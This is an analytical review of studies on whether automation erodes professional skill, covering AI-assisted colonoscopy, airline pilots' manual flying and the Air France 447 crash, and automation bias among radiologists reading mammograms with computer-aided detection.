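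The researchers excluded about 70% of the 18,962 patients, including those with known polyps or inflammatory bowel disease and anyone examined by a novice. They then used propensity score matching to pair patients from AI rooms with patients from ordinary rooms who were similar in age, sex, reason for the examination and cleanness of the bowel. That left 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

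*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference report on the same data, reports that doctors found an adenoma in 40.5% of patients when using the AI and in 32.4% without it. With the AI, they also found more sessile serrated lesions (6.9% against 4.5%), the flat growths that some of the Polish study's critics worried about.

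To check whether unaided detection declined over the three years, the researchers used cumulative-sum analysis, a method for spotting drift. The analyst keeps a running score that falls with each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma and rises with each one that finds none. The analyst sizes the steps so that a doctor who performs exactly to standard stays level. If the standard is finding adenomas in 30% of patients, each find subtracts 0.7 and each blank adds 0.3. Over 50 colonoscopies, a doctor who finds adenomas in 15 patients ends where she started, and one who finds them in 11 ends four points higher. One bad week barely changes the score, but if the second doctor continues at that rate, hers rises another four points with every 50 patients.

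The analyst also draws two limits on the chart. A score below the lower limit counts as acceptable performance, and a score above the upper limit counts as unacceptable. A score between the two is inconclusive.

Misawa and colleagues scored the unaided colonoscopies in blocks of 50, separating "high detectors", whose ADR before the AI was at least 25%, from "low detectors", whose ADR was below 25%. The high detectors' score fell below the acceptable limit, which means they consistently did better than the standard. The low detectors' score stayed between the two limits. Okumura and colleagues concluded that unaided detection "was maintained and did not decline over time".

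For the high detectors, the result is evidence against a steady erosion of skill. The evidence for the low detectors is weaker, because a score between the limits is inconclusive. The method also depends on the chosen standard. If a doctor's detection rate slipped from 40% to 34% soon after the AI arrived and stayed there, she would still beat a standard of 30%, so her score would keep falling and would not reveal the decline. The average doctor also contributed only about 44 unaided colonoscopies to the matched data over three years, less than a single block of 50, so the score can describe the group but not any one doctor.

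Pedersen and colleagues object that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to the AI. If experience added four points to a doctor's unaided detection rate over that time and reliance on the AI took away three, the chart would show a one-point gain. Leaving out novices reduces this problem but does not remove it, and the hospital had no group of doctors working without the AI for comparison.

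*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, welcomed the study as the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It also notes that the research team included people who developed CADe systems. That is a good reason to repeat the study elsewhere but not much of a reason to disbelieve the result, because the two groups of patients were well matched and a detection rate leaves limited room for interpretation.

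### The cancers found without AI

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, the Oxford doctors Henry and East accept that the Yokohama study makes deskilling look like less of a problem, at least in Japan. But they noticed in its supplementary data that detection rates for larger adenomas, adenomas with high-grade dysplasia (cells close to becoming cancer) and invasive cancers were all significantly higher in the group without AI. They worry that the AI's boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones.

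In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers confirmed that the group without AI had higher percentages of high-grade adenomas (4.6% against 3.0%) and cancers (1.8% against 0.7%). They also gave the counts, which were small, with 79 high-grade adenomas against 72 and 31 cancers against 16.

The percentages are probably shares of all the growths that doctors found, not shares of patients. Each group had 2,356 patients, so 31 cancers would be 1.3%, not 1.8%. The percentages match the counts if doctors found about 1,720 growths without AI and about 2,400 with it. In that case, the AI would lower the percentages simply by adding small growths to the total.

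The difference in high-grade adenomas nearly disappears when they are counted per patient. Cancers are still about twice as common in the group without AI, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 25.

The reply's best argument is that the cancers were large, averaging 20.6 mm across. An experienced endoscopist rarely needs a box on the screen to see a tumour that size, or overlooks one because there is a box somewhere else. A difference between the patients that matching on four characteristics would not catch is the likelier cause. A weaker argument in the reply is that doctors may have been good at finding lesions without AI because they had learned from using it. But if these tumours were too large for the AI to help with, that learning would not have mattered either.

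Whichever side is right, the cancers are not evidence of deskilling, since the doctors found more of them when they worked alone. The dispute is about whether the AI distracts doctors while it is on, and later American data offer some reassurance on that point. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes an analysis of health records in which the rate of interval cancers, those that appear after one colonoscopy and before the next is due, was nearly half the rate under earlier practice when colonoscopies were AI-assisted. This comparison is also between different periods, so better equipment or training could explain part of the difference. No randomised trial had shown that AI reduces bowel cancer by the time *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* appeared in September 2026.

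### Doctors who learned with the AI

Letter writers responding to the Polish deskilling study warned that trainees who learn with AI might never develop a good search pattern of their own. In a small Kraków study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six new endoscopists, three trained with AI and three without. The software was ENDO-AID, the same system as in the deskilling study. Training took at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the researchers then examined each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after qualifying.

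The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other doctors. They also found sessile serrated lesions in more patients (12.5% compared with 7.1%), the reverse of what the letter writers feared. They took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although 38% of the withdrawal times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

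The analysis compares 6,000 patients, but for this question the study is closer to a comparison of six doctors. The trainees were not randomly assigned to their training, and individual endoscopists differ enormously. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed the other three, a random split would put the best three in the AI group one time in 20. The study makes it a bit less likely that AI training damages a beginner's detection skill, but it doesn't show whether experts lose a skill they already have.

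### Does the loss fade once the AI is gone?

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result and their own could both be right, because the Polish figures come from a period when doctors were still using AI for some colonoscopies and the Norwegian ones from after it was removed. If working with AI gets doctors into the habit of waiting for the AI's box (and viewers' eyes do move less when the boxes are on), the habit should be strongest while they are still using it. They therefore think the loss may be temporary and disappear some time after the AI is removed.

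| Study | Doctors | When they worked unaided | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced, Poland | On AI-off days, in the first months of mixed use | ADR fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced, Norway | After removal | PDR-5 went from 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced, Norway | After removal | PDR-5 went from 31.9% to 36.3% |
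| Okumura and colleagues | 53, none of them novices, Japan | In rooms without AI, over three years of mixed use | No decline in the running score |

The Yokohama study tests this idea because it also involved mixed use. According to *Reply to Henry and East*, the endoscopists did colonoscopies with and without AI throughout. If mixed use were enough to cause the loss, it should have appeared there, but it did not.

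The hypothesis is compatible with these results only if it is modified. Perhaps the loss comes in the first few months and then fades as doctors adapt, even if they keep using the AI. The Polish researchers looked only at those first months, while the Yokohama chart covers three years, so a bad first quarter could easily go unnoticed. Or perhaps the way doctors switch between working with and without the AI matters. Its use depended on the date in Poland and on the room in Yokohama. A doctor who has had the AI all day may find it harder to adjust the next morning than one who moves between rooms, but nobody has tested this.

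The other explanation for the three studies' differing results, which seems more likely, is that most of the Polish decline had nothing to do with AI. The Polish doctors' detection rate was also down on days when they used AI, and two later studies with more procedures found no comparable drop. But neither later study could have detected a loss of two or three points that lasted a few months, so a modest temporary effect remains quite possible.

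The Norwegian data could fit a temporary loss of skill. The experienced doctors each did about 174 colonoscopies after the AI was removed. If each had been six points worse for the first 50 and then recovered fully, their average detection rate over the whole phase would have dropped by 1.7 points. It fell by 1.1, and the data allow for a fall of nearly five. Pedersen and colleagues could check for a temporary loss by comparing the first few weeks after removal with later ones in their existing records. They cannot check how their doctors would have done without AI during the middle phase, because every colonoscopy in that phase used it. A proper test would need unaided examinations by the same doctors before the AI was introduced, during mixed use and after its removal.

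Even if the loss fades after the AI is removed, that would only partly reassure hospitals, because few of them plan to remove it. Doctors need their unaided skill when the software fails during months of regular use. The Polish and Japanese studies are closer to that situation than the Norwegian one.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the editorial that praised the Yokohama study, says the Polish doctors' detection fell after the AI was withdrawn, "especially among less experienced endoscopists". Both claims are wrong, because the AI was still in use on other patients and all 19 doctors were experienced, as The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* also reports. A hospital that believed the editorial might restrict AI to experienced doctors, thinking experience protects them, but they are the only doctors in whom anyone has reported a fall.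 In Norway it was the inexperienced doctors who gained from the AI, and they showed no clear loss afterwards.

ACCEPT, the randomised trial that the four Polish clinics belonged to, will provide much more data. It was planned for at least 9,252 people in Norway, Poland and Spain, according to Clínic Barcelona's *ACCEPT trial*. It had enrolled 10,000 participants by April 2024, according to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*, and will compare adenoma detection first and cancer cases and deaths later. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a February 2026 article, describes the trial as still under way.

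The study's main comparison will not settle the question of deskilling, because the doctors who examine patients without AI are using it on other patients in the same period. But clinics joined at different times, from late 2021 onwards. If the researchers also collected each clinic's detection rates from before it joined, they could see whether unaided detection drops when a clinic starts using AI, and compare it with detection in the same months at clinics that had not yet started. If it dropped at clinic after clinic once AI was introduced, whatever the season or the state of the waiting list, the drop would be hard to attribute to anything else.

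## Airline pilots and manual flying

Airlines have used automation for far longer than endoscopy clinics have, and they regularly test their pilots with it switched off. Pilots also resemble Bainbridge's plant operator more than endoscopists do, because a pilot who engages the autopilot lets go of the controls.

### What the automation does

On an airliner, the autopilot moves the control surfaces and the autothrottle sets the engine power. Both usually follow commands from the flight management computer. Before departure, the pilots enter the route as a series of waypoints with altitudes and speeds. The computer then tracks the aircraft's position, registers when the aircraft reaches each waypoint and directs it to the next. A separate alerting system monitors the instruments and reports failures.

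Pilots can switch these systems off one at a time, so some manual flying is more manual than others. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot may keep the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show which way to steer. If she also turns off the flight director, she flies on "raw data", working out what to do from her height, speed, heading and position.

Most airline pilots do little manual flying. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, studied 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fare airline. They had flown an average of 25 flights in the previous month but only three extended manual approaches, in which the pilot disconnects the autopilot before or soon after the start of the final descent. Company policy accounts for some of the differences between pilots. Ebbatson notes that, of two prominent European low-cost airlines,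 one encouraged hand-flying wherever possible and the other preferred automation.

### Recent practice and control accuracy

Ebbatson tested the 66 pilots in a simulator immediately after their annual licence check, and he and his colleagues published the results in *Ergonomics* in 2010. Each pilot flew with one engine shut down, in a crosswind, without autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. They had to descend through cloud using the instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams marking the ideal path to the runway. When they could not see the runway at the minimum height, they had to climb away. An examiner graded the flying, and the simulator recorded how closely the pilots held their path and speed and how much they moved the controls.

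The examiners rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but weak, meaning they kept the aircraft safe but should not be an example to others. All of them had just passed their licence check. 77% said flying automated aircraft had made them worse at flying by hand.

Pilots' total flying hours were not significantly related to any measure. But pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held a steadier airspeed on the approach (the correlation between practice and unsteadiness was −0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation). They also tended to make smaller control movements. Ebbatson concluded that recent hand-flying matters more than hand-flying over a whole career, and that the skill probably decays "quite rapidly" without frequent practice.

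The statistical evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The thesis covers 74 performance measures. Judging by its printed p-values, Ebbatson seems to have used a two-sided test for career experience but a one-sided test for recent practice, which is easier to pass because it counts only links in the expected direction. With two-sided tests for both, five of the 74 measures are linked to recent practice and six to career hours on older, less automated aircraft, while chance alone would produce about four of each. All the links run in the expected direction, and the airspeed result is the most convincing because it concerns how the aircraft flew as well as how the pilot moved the controls. But it is a single result from 46 pilots.

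Cause and effect could also run the other way. Pilots mostly choose when to disconnect the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may do it more often because they enjoy it or feel safe.

### Long-haul and short-haul crews

A pilot's schedule leaves less room for choice. Short-haul pilots may land several times a day, while long-haul pilots land a few times a month. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, used this difference to study practice, testing 126 pilots from one European airline. The airline's rostering department picked the pilots at random, which prevents confident pilots from volunteering and making the results look better. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the four groups in a later analysis of the same data:

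| Group | Pilots | Average age | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

The short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator and the long-haul pilots flew an A340 simulator. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, in gusty wind and light rain, with cloud down to 270 feet. The pilots then had to stay on the radio beams using raw data.

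Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school. The short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had left flight school earlier, but they landed about seven times as often. If age or time since training had been the main cause, the captains should have flown worse than the first officers.

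An earlier paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, probably part of the same sample. The captains' typical error was about two and a half times as large as the first officers' sideways and more than twice as large vertically. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) exceeded the limits pilots must stay within to keep their licence. Chance would produce a difference in failures that large about 7% of the time, but the differences in average error are far too large to be chance.

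Both groups flew Airbus aircraft with similar automation, so the study is better evidence about infrequent practice than about automation itself. The long-haul pilots had fewer landings mainly because their flights were longer. The subtitle of *Flying the Needles*, "Flight Deck Automation Erodes Fine-Motor Flying Skills Among Airline Pilots", is a stronger claim than this comparison supports. The A340 is also more than four times as heavy as the A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but no pilot flew both simulators, so the aircraft itself may explain some of the gap.

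Some long-haul pilots may also have tolerated small errors that they could have corrected. *Stirring the Pot* distinguishes pilots who keep correcting, and so weave around the ideal path, from pilots who accept a small, steady error to save effort. On the vertical path, 78% of short-haul results and 57% of long-haul results fell into the first category. This resembles a change in criterion, but the researchers had asked everyone to fly as accurately as possible, so it is less likely to be the whole explanation.

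### Hand control and keeping track

Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), studied which flying skills decline in automated cockpits. Their 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. The pilots flew a NASA simulator for about five hours with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

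Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot in service to stay in practice, leaving the flight director on. Only two said they sometimes switched off both. Their hand control was still mostly sound. Flying an arrival on raw data, they went off course on one of 48 assigned courses and missed five of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet. On the approach, three deviations from the radio beams were large enough to count, and the pilots noticed them quickly and broke off the approach to try again. The main exception was the busy climb after an abandoned landing, when they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

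This result seems to contradict the long-haul results because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as a course needle at the end of its scale. A pilot could fly much less precisely than a short-haul colleague and still pass. Together, the two studies suggest that long-haul pilots' handling becomes less precise but seldom dangerous.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by ground radio beacons instead of the computer. None practised this in service. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they remembered how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged where they should abandon the landing, usually by three nautical miles or more, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude off the chart and said it aloud but did not descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without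 such an error.

Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the alerts that normally report them:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned path or neared a stall | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| Airspeed wrong on every display | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

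Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they then had trouble working out which instrument to believe and what to do in the meantime. Every pilot who failed to compare altimeters left the assigned altitude. With the airspeed fault, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half of them triggered it at least four times.

These tasks resemble checking a machine's work more closely than hand-flying does. While the computer navigates, the pilot has to know where the aircraft should be and what should happen next to notice a wrong turn. Casner described the mental effort to Inside Science as having to "build that picture, rely on it, and update it". Someone reviewing an AI-written analysis likewise needs an idea of what a sound result would look like, and has to decide which of two conflicting figures is wrong. The pilots may have kept their hand-flying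 skill while becoming worse at maintaining that picture. If so, a reviewer who can still write good code or run a good experiment may not be equally good at finding faults in someone else's.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose attention drifted more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). With 16 pilots, the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow along with the computer and lose them if they leave it to work alone. But perhaps some people are simply better at concentrating, both in routine flight and in an emergency.

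The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how well these 16 pilots would have done before they started flying automated aircraft. Recognising a false instrument reading may always have been harder for them than holding a heading, and three of them said they had not had considerable training in it. Ebbatson's study and the Airbus study have the same gap, because all three studies tested each pilot once and compared pilots with different habits, or one kind of task with another. They can suggest that less practice goes with worse flying, but they cannot show when the decline began or how fast it went, since they count a long-haul pilot in his first year and one in his twentieth as equally out of practice.

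A better study would test the same pilots before they moved from short-haul to long-haul flying and again every few months afterwards. Airlines routinely transfer pilots this way, and many of these pilots already fly in a simulator several times a year.

### Air France 447

The crash of Air France flight 447 is the usual example of pilots who could not cope when the automation disconnected. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published a second-by-second account of the flight in its final report in July 2012.

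About three and a half hours into the flight, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. At 2:10:05, at 35,000 feet, ice probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The displayed speed on the left side fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also dropped from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers stop a pilot from pulling the nose up far enough to stall, or lose the smooth airflow that holds the aircraft up. Alternate law lacks that protection. The copilots now had to control the flight path and engine power and prevent a stall themselves, while some of the speed readings were false.

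The copilot at the controls made large, rapid movements to level the wings and within ten seconds raised the nose to as much as 11 degrees above level, from about 2.5 degrees in the cruise. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other copilot read out warning messages in a disorganised way, then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The nose came down partly, but 46 seconds after the disconnection the stall warning began to sound continuously and the flying pilot pulled up again. Within about a minute of the disconnection the original fault had cleared and all three speed displays agreed, but by then the aircraft was close to a stall or already in one.

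The captain returned about a minute and a half after the trouble began. At almost the same moment, the stall warning stopped because the aircraft was flying so slowly and at such a steep angle that the computers rejected the speed readings. When the flying pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. None of the three pilots diagnosed the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

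The BEA lists poor control inputs among the causes, but most of the human failures it names are failures to recognize what was happening. The crew did not connect the lost airspeed readings with the procedure for that fault. They noticed late that the aircraft had left its flight path, did not recognize the approach to the stall, and never identified the stall. This looks like the weakness Casner and colleagues found. In their study, the airspeed fault was also a probe failure, and nearly all of the pilots reached the stall warning, but 14 of the 16 responded by lowering the nose.

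Lost practice explains the accident only in part. *Stirring the Pot* cites it as one of several accidents that revealed poor manual flying caused by a lack of recent practice and training. The pilots' logbooks partly support this explanation. In the previous 30 days, the captain had made three landings and the copilot in the left seat had made two, which is typical of long-haul crews. Before the trip to Rio, that copilot had not landed an A330 for 80 days, and he flew the outbound leg himself to keep his rating current.

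But more landings would not have given the crew practice at recovering a jet in the thin air at 35,000 feet, where airline pilots almost always leave the autopilot on. The investigators' interim report in July 2011 found that the copilots had received no high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Their case is closer to never having learned a skill than to losing one. The captain had practised the airspeed procedure in a simulator in 1997 and again in the 2008–2009 training season. He did not recognise the stall either, but he had returned to the cockpit after it began and faced contradictory displays. The accident is good evidence that a sudden handover can overwhelm a trained crew, but it doesn't show how much skill these pilots had lost.

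### Recency rules, checks and hand-flying

Aviation regulators have long assumed that flying skills fade, and their rules mainly require recent experience and regular performance checks. Airline pilots must usually have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, and a pilot who falls short can make them up in a simulator. In Britain, according to Ebbatson, airlines had to check their pilots' proficiency twice a year and the licence check came once a year, but these checks required only a small set of hand-flying tasks.

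In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration also issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying in ordinary service when appropriate, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. That September, a joint working group of regulators, companies and researchers called for better guidance on managing automation. A draft followed much later, as Werfelman (2022) reported in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, and the final text came out in November 2022.

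The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) says that every pilot should be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand, including the pilot who is only monitoring. It recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for hand-flying on normal flights so that pilots stay proficient. It also treats monitoring as a skill that needs its own training and asks airlines to cover malfunctions that have no procedure. This is close to the part of the job Casner's pilots found hardest. The guidance is advisory, and airlines may meet the underlying training rules in other ways.

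The recency rule may keep out pilots who have barely flown, but judging by the simulator studies, it does not keep the others accurate. The long-haul captains in the Airbus study averaged 3.5 landings a month, or more than ten in 90 days, over three times what the rule requires. In the 2014 comparison, about a quarter of such captains still strayed outside the licensing limits. The rule also counts a landing even if the autopilot flew most of the approach.

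Simulator checks did not close the gap either. Those captains and the first officers who outflew them all had four simulator sessions a year. The captains' two most recent sessions had concentrated more on decisions such as whether to divert, while the first officers had practised manual flying, so the content of the training may matter more than the number of sessions. More than a fifth of Ebbatson's pilots flew weakly just after passing a check. Among Casner's pilots, the seven who at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the faults no better than the rest, though sixteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Casner and colleagues suspect that such practice covers only a few familiar failures.

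The case for hand-flying in service is somewhat better, since short-haul crews and Ebbatson's more practised pilots both flew more accurately. But it rests on comparisons between pilots, and the practice has its own risks. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to hand-fly an approach to East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They became slightly high, lost too much speed and landed so heavily that the tail struck the runway, causing substantial damage. Investigators partly blamed the pilot's manual flying skill. Pilots told Ebbatson that they felt caught between making such mistakes with passengers aboard and losing the skill through lack of practice. Flight data monitoring may discourage them further, because it records clumsy manual approaches that they may then be asked about.

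Many airlines still limited hand-flying years after the 2013 alert. In a 2019 pilot survey by the International Air Transport Association, only 36% said that their company's policy supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*. Because policies differ, researchers could test their effect directly. If an airline that discourages hand-flying changed its policy, researchers could test its pilots in a simulator before the change and a year after, alongside pilots at an airline that kept its policy. Accident rates alone are weak evidence of a policy's effect, because fatal accidents are rare and aircraft, training and routes change at the same time.

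## Radiologists reading scans with computer assistance

Radiologists have used detection software longer than endoscopists have. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998. According to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, the share of American digital screening mammograms read with the software rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

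Radiologists may miss a cancer while using the software because it marked the wrong place or nothing at all, an error called automation bias. They may also find fewer cancers when they later read without it, which is called deskilling. Nearly all the radiology research concerns automation bias.

### How radiologists read mammograms

A screening mammogram normally includes two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. The radiologist looks for masses, distorted tissue and clusters of tiny calcium specks, called microcalcifications, which can be an early sign of cancer. *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists* calls this a challenging visual task because normal tissue lies over abnormal tissue in a flat image. Earlier mammograms of the same woman help the radiologist see what has changed.

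The radiologist decides whether to recall a woman for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer she recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer she does not recall. In signal detection terms, sensitivity is the hit rate and specificity is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

In most European countries two radiologists read every mammogram, and further discussion settles doubtful cases, according to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. A radiologist in such a programme reads hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

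With older computer-aided detection (CAD), the radiologist reads the images alone, then calls up the software's marks and decides whether any of them matters. Lehman, a breast radiologist, and her colleagues calculated that CAD would, at best, reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists who use it soon learn to dismiss nearly every mark.

Current AI gives each suspicious region a score, typically from 1 to 100, and usually shows the scores while the radiologist reads. It makes far fewer false marks than older software, so radiologists can give more weight to its scores and to the absence of a mark. Some programmes also use it to decide how many people read each mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI rated low or intermediate risk, two read those it rated high risk, and all of them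 saw its marks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* contrasts this with ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists could not see the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the mammogram went to the discussion meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Radiologists who work this way still read unaided every day.

### Older software in American clinics

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all by 271 American radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Cancer registries recorded which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of their mammogram, or before the next one if that came sooner.

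| Radiologists | Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 271 | Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| All 271 | Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| 107 who read both ways | Sensitivity | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| 107 who read both ways | Specificity | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Across all the radiologists, CAD made no significant difference to either measure. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software, in case they were still learning to use it, did not change this result.

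The 107 radiologists who read both ways offer a more informative comparison, because each is compared with herself and differences in talent drop out. They caught fewer cancers with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, interval 0.29 to 0.97). They also recalled slightly fewer healthy women, so a stricter threshold for recall could explain part of the gap, but not much of it. Their d′ was about 2.5 without CAD and 2.3 with it, and if only the threshold had changed, sensitivity would have fallen by about one percentage point instead of six.

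This is probably because radiologists took a missing mark as reassurance. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it.

However, this comparison rests on few cancers, despite including 383,562 mammograms. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 of them without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at a rate of about five per 1,000 women. The six-point gap then amounts to about 14 women. The radiologists may also have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms, or at clinics with different patients. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup.

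### The safety-net effect

A radiologist who knows software will check her work may search less carefully beforehand. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this with 52 non-radiologists. Each searched 100 artificial images for clusters of microcalcifications, once without CAD and once with prompts that appeared after a first unaided search. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 48 participants.

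Participants looked at less of the image in that first search when they knew the prompts were coming. They found more of the targets that CAD marked, but the two conditions did not differ significantly for unmarked targets.

The experiment therefore supports half of the safety-net idea, since people searched less but did not clearly miss more as a result. Radiologists might behave differently because they have a practised way of searching and a patient's health is at stake.

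The safety-net effect could also lead researchers to overestimate the software's benefit. In many trials of CAD, radiologists recorded a decision before seeing the marks and another just after, and the researchers credited CAD with the cancers added in between. If the first search was careless because the marks were coming, the radiologist would have found some of those cancers on an ordinary day without CAD. Yuichi Mori raised a similar worry about the colonoscopy trials, but there the suspected cause was a loss of skill after months of AI use, which the safety-net effect does not require.

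### Wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means a normal result, 2 a harmless finding and 5 a very likely cancer. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

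| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram carried a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have done alone. The table therefore doesn't show that wrong advice lowered the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by 60 points, although Sánchez describes a fall of that size. If they would have rated half of the mammograms correctly by themselves, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30.

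There were many more wrong suggestions than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the answers. Choosing the exact category is harder than deciding whether to recall a woman, so some of these errors would have made no difference in a clinic.

Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not eliminate it. When the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists chose the right category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still chose the wrong category on more than half of the mammograms. They were also less inclined than inexperienced radiologists to follow suggestions that were too high.

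Radiologists might respond to a colleague's wrong advice in the same way as they do to an AI's. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases.

### Cancers that the AI misses

For a person checking a machine's work, the more important failure is a fault that the machine does not flag. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied this with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial system. Eye trackers recorded where they looked. The researchers had chosen the set so that the AI was wrong on 28 mammograms, missing 14 cancers and wrongly marking 14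 normal mammograms.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also paused slightly less often on those mammograms, 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Their eye movements did not change on mammograms where the AI was right, according to a comment from the researchers in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026).

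On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, even though false marks might be expected to cause needless recalls. The AI's scores may explain the improvement, since a low score can reassure a reader as much as an absent mark does. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious without AI. The AI marked three places but scored them only 35%, 35% and 10%, and with those scores in view, just two readers still thought the woman needed a recall.

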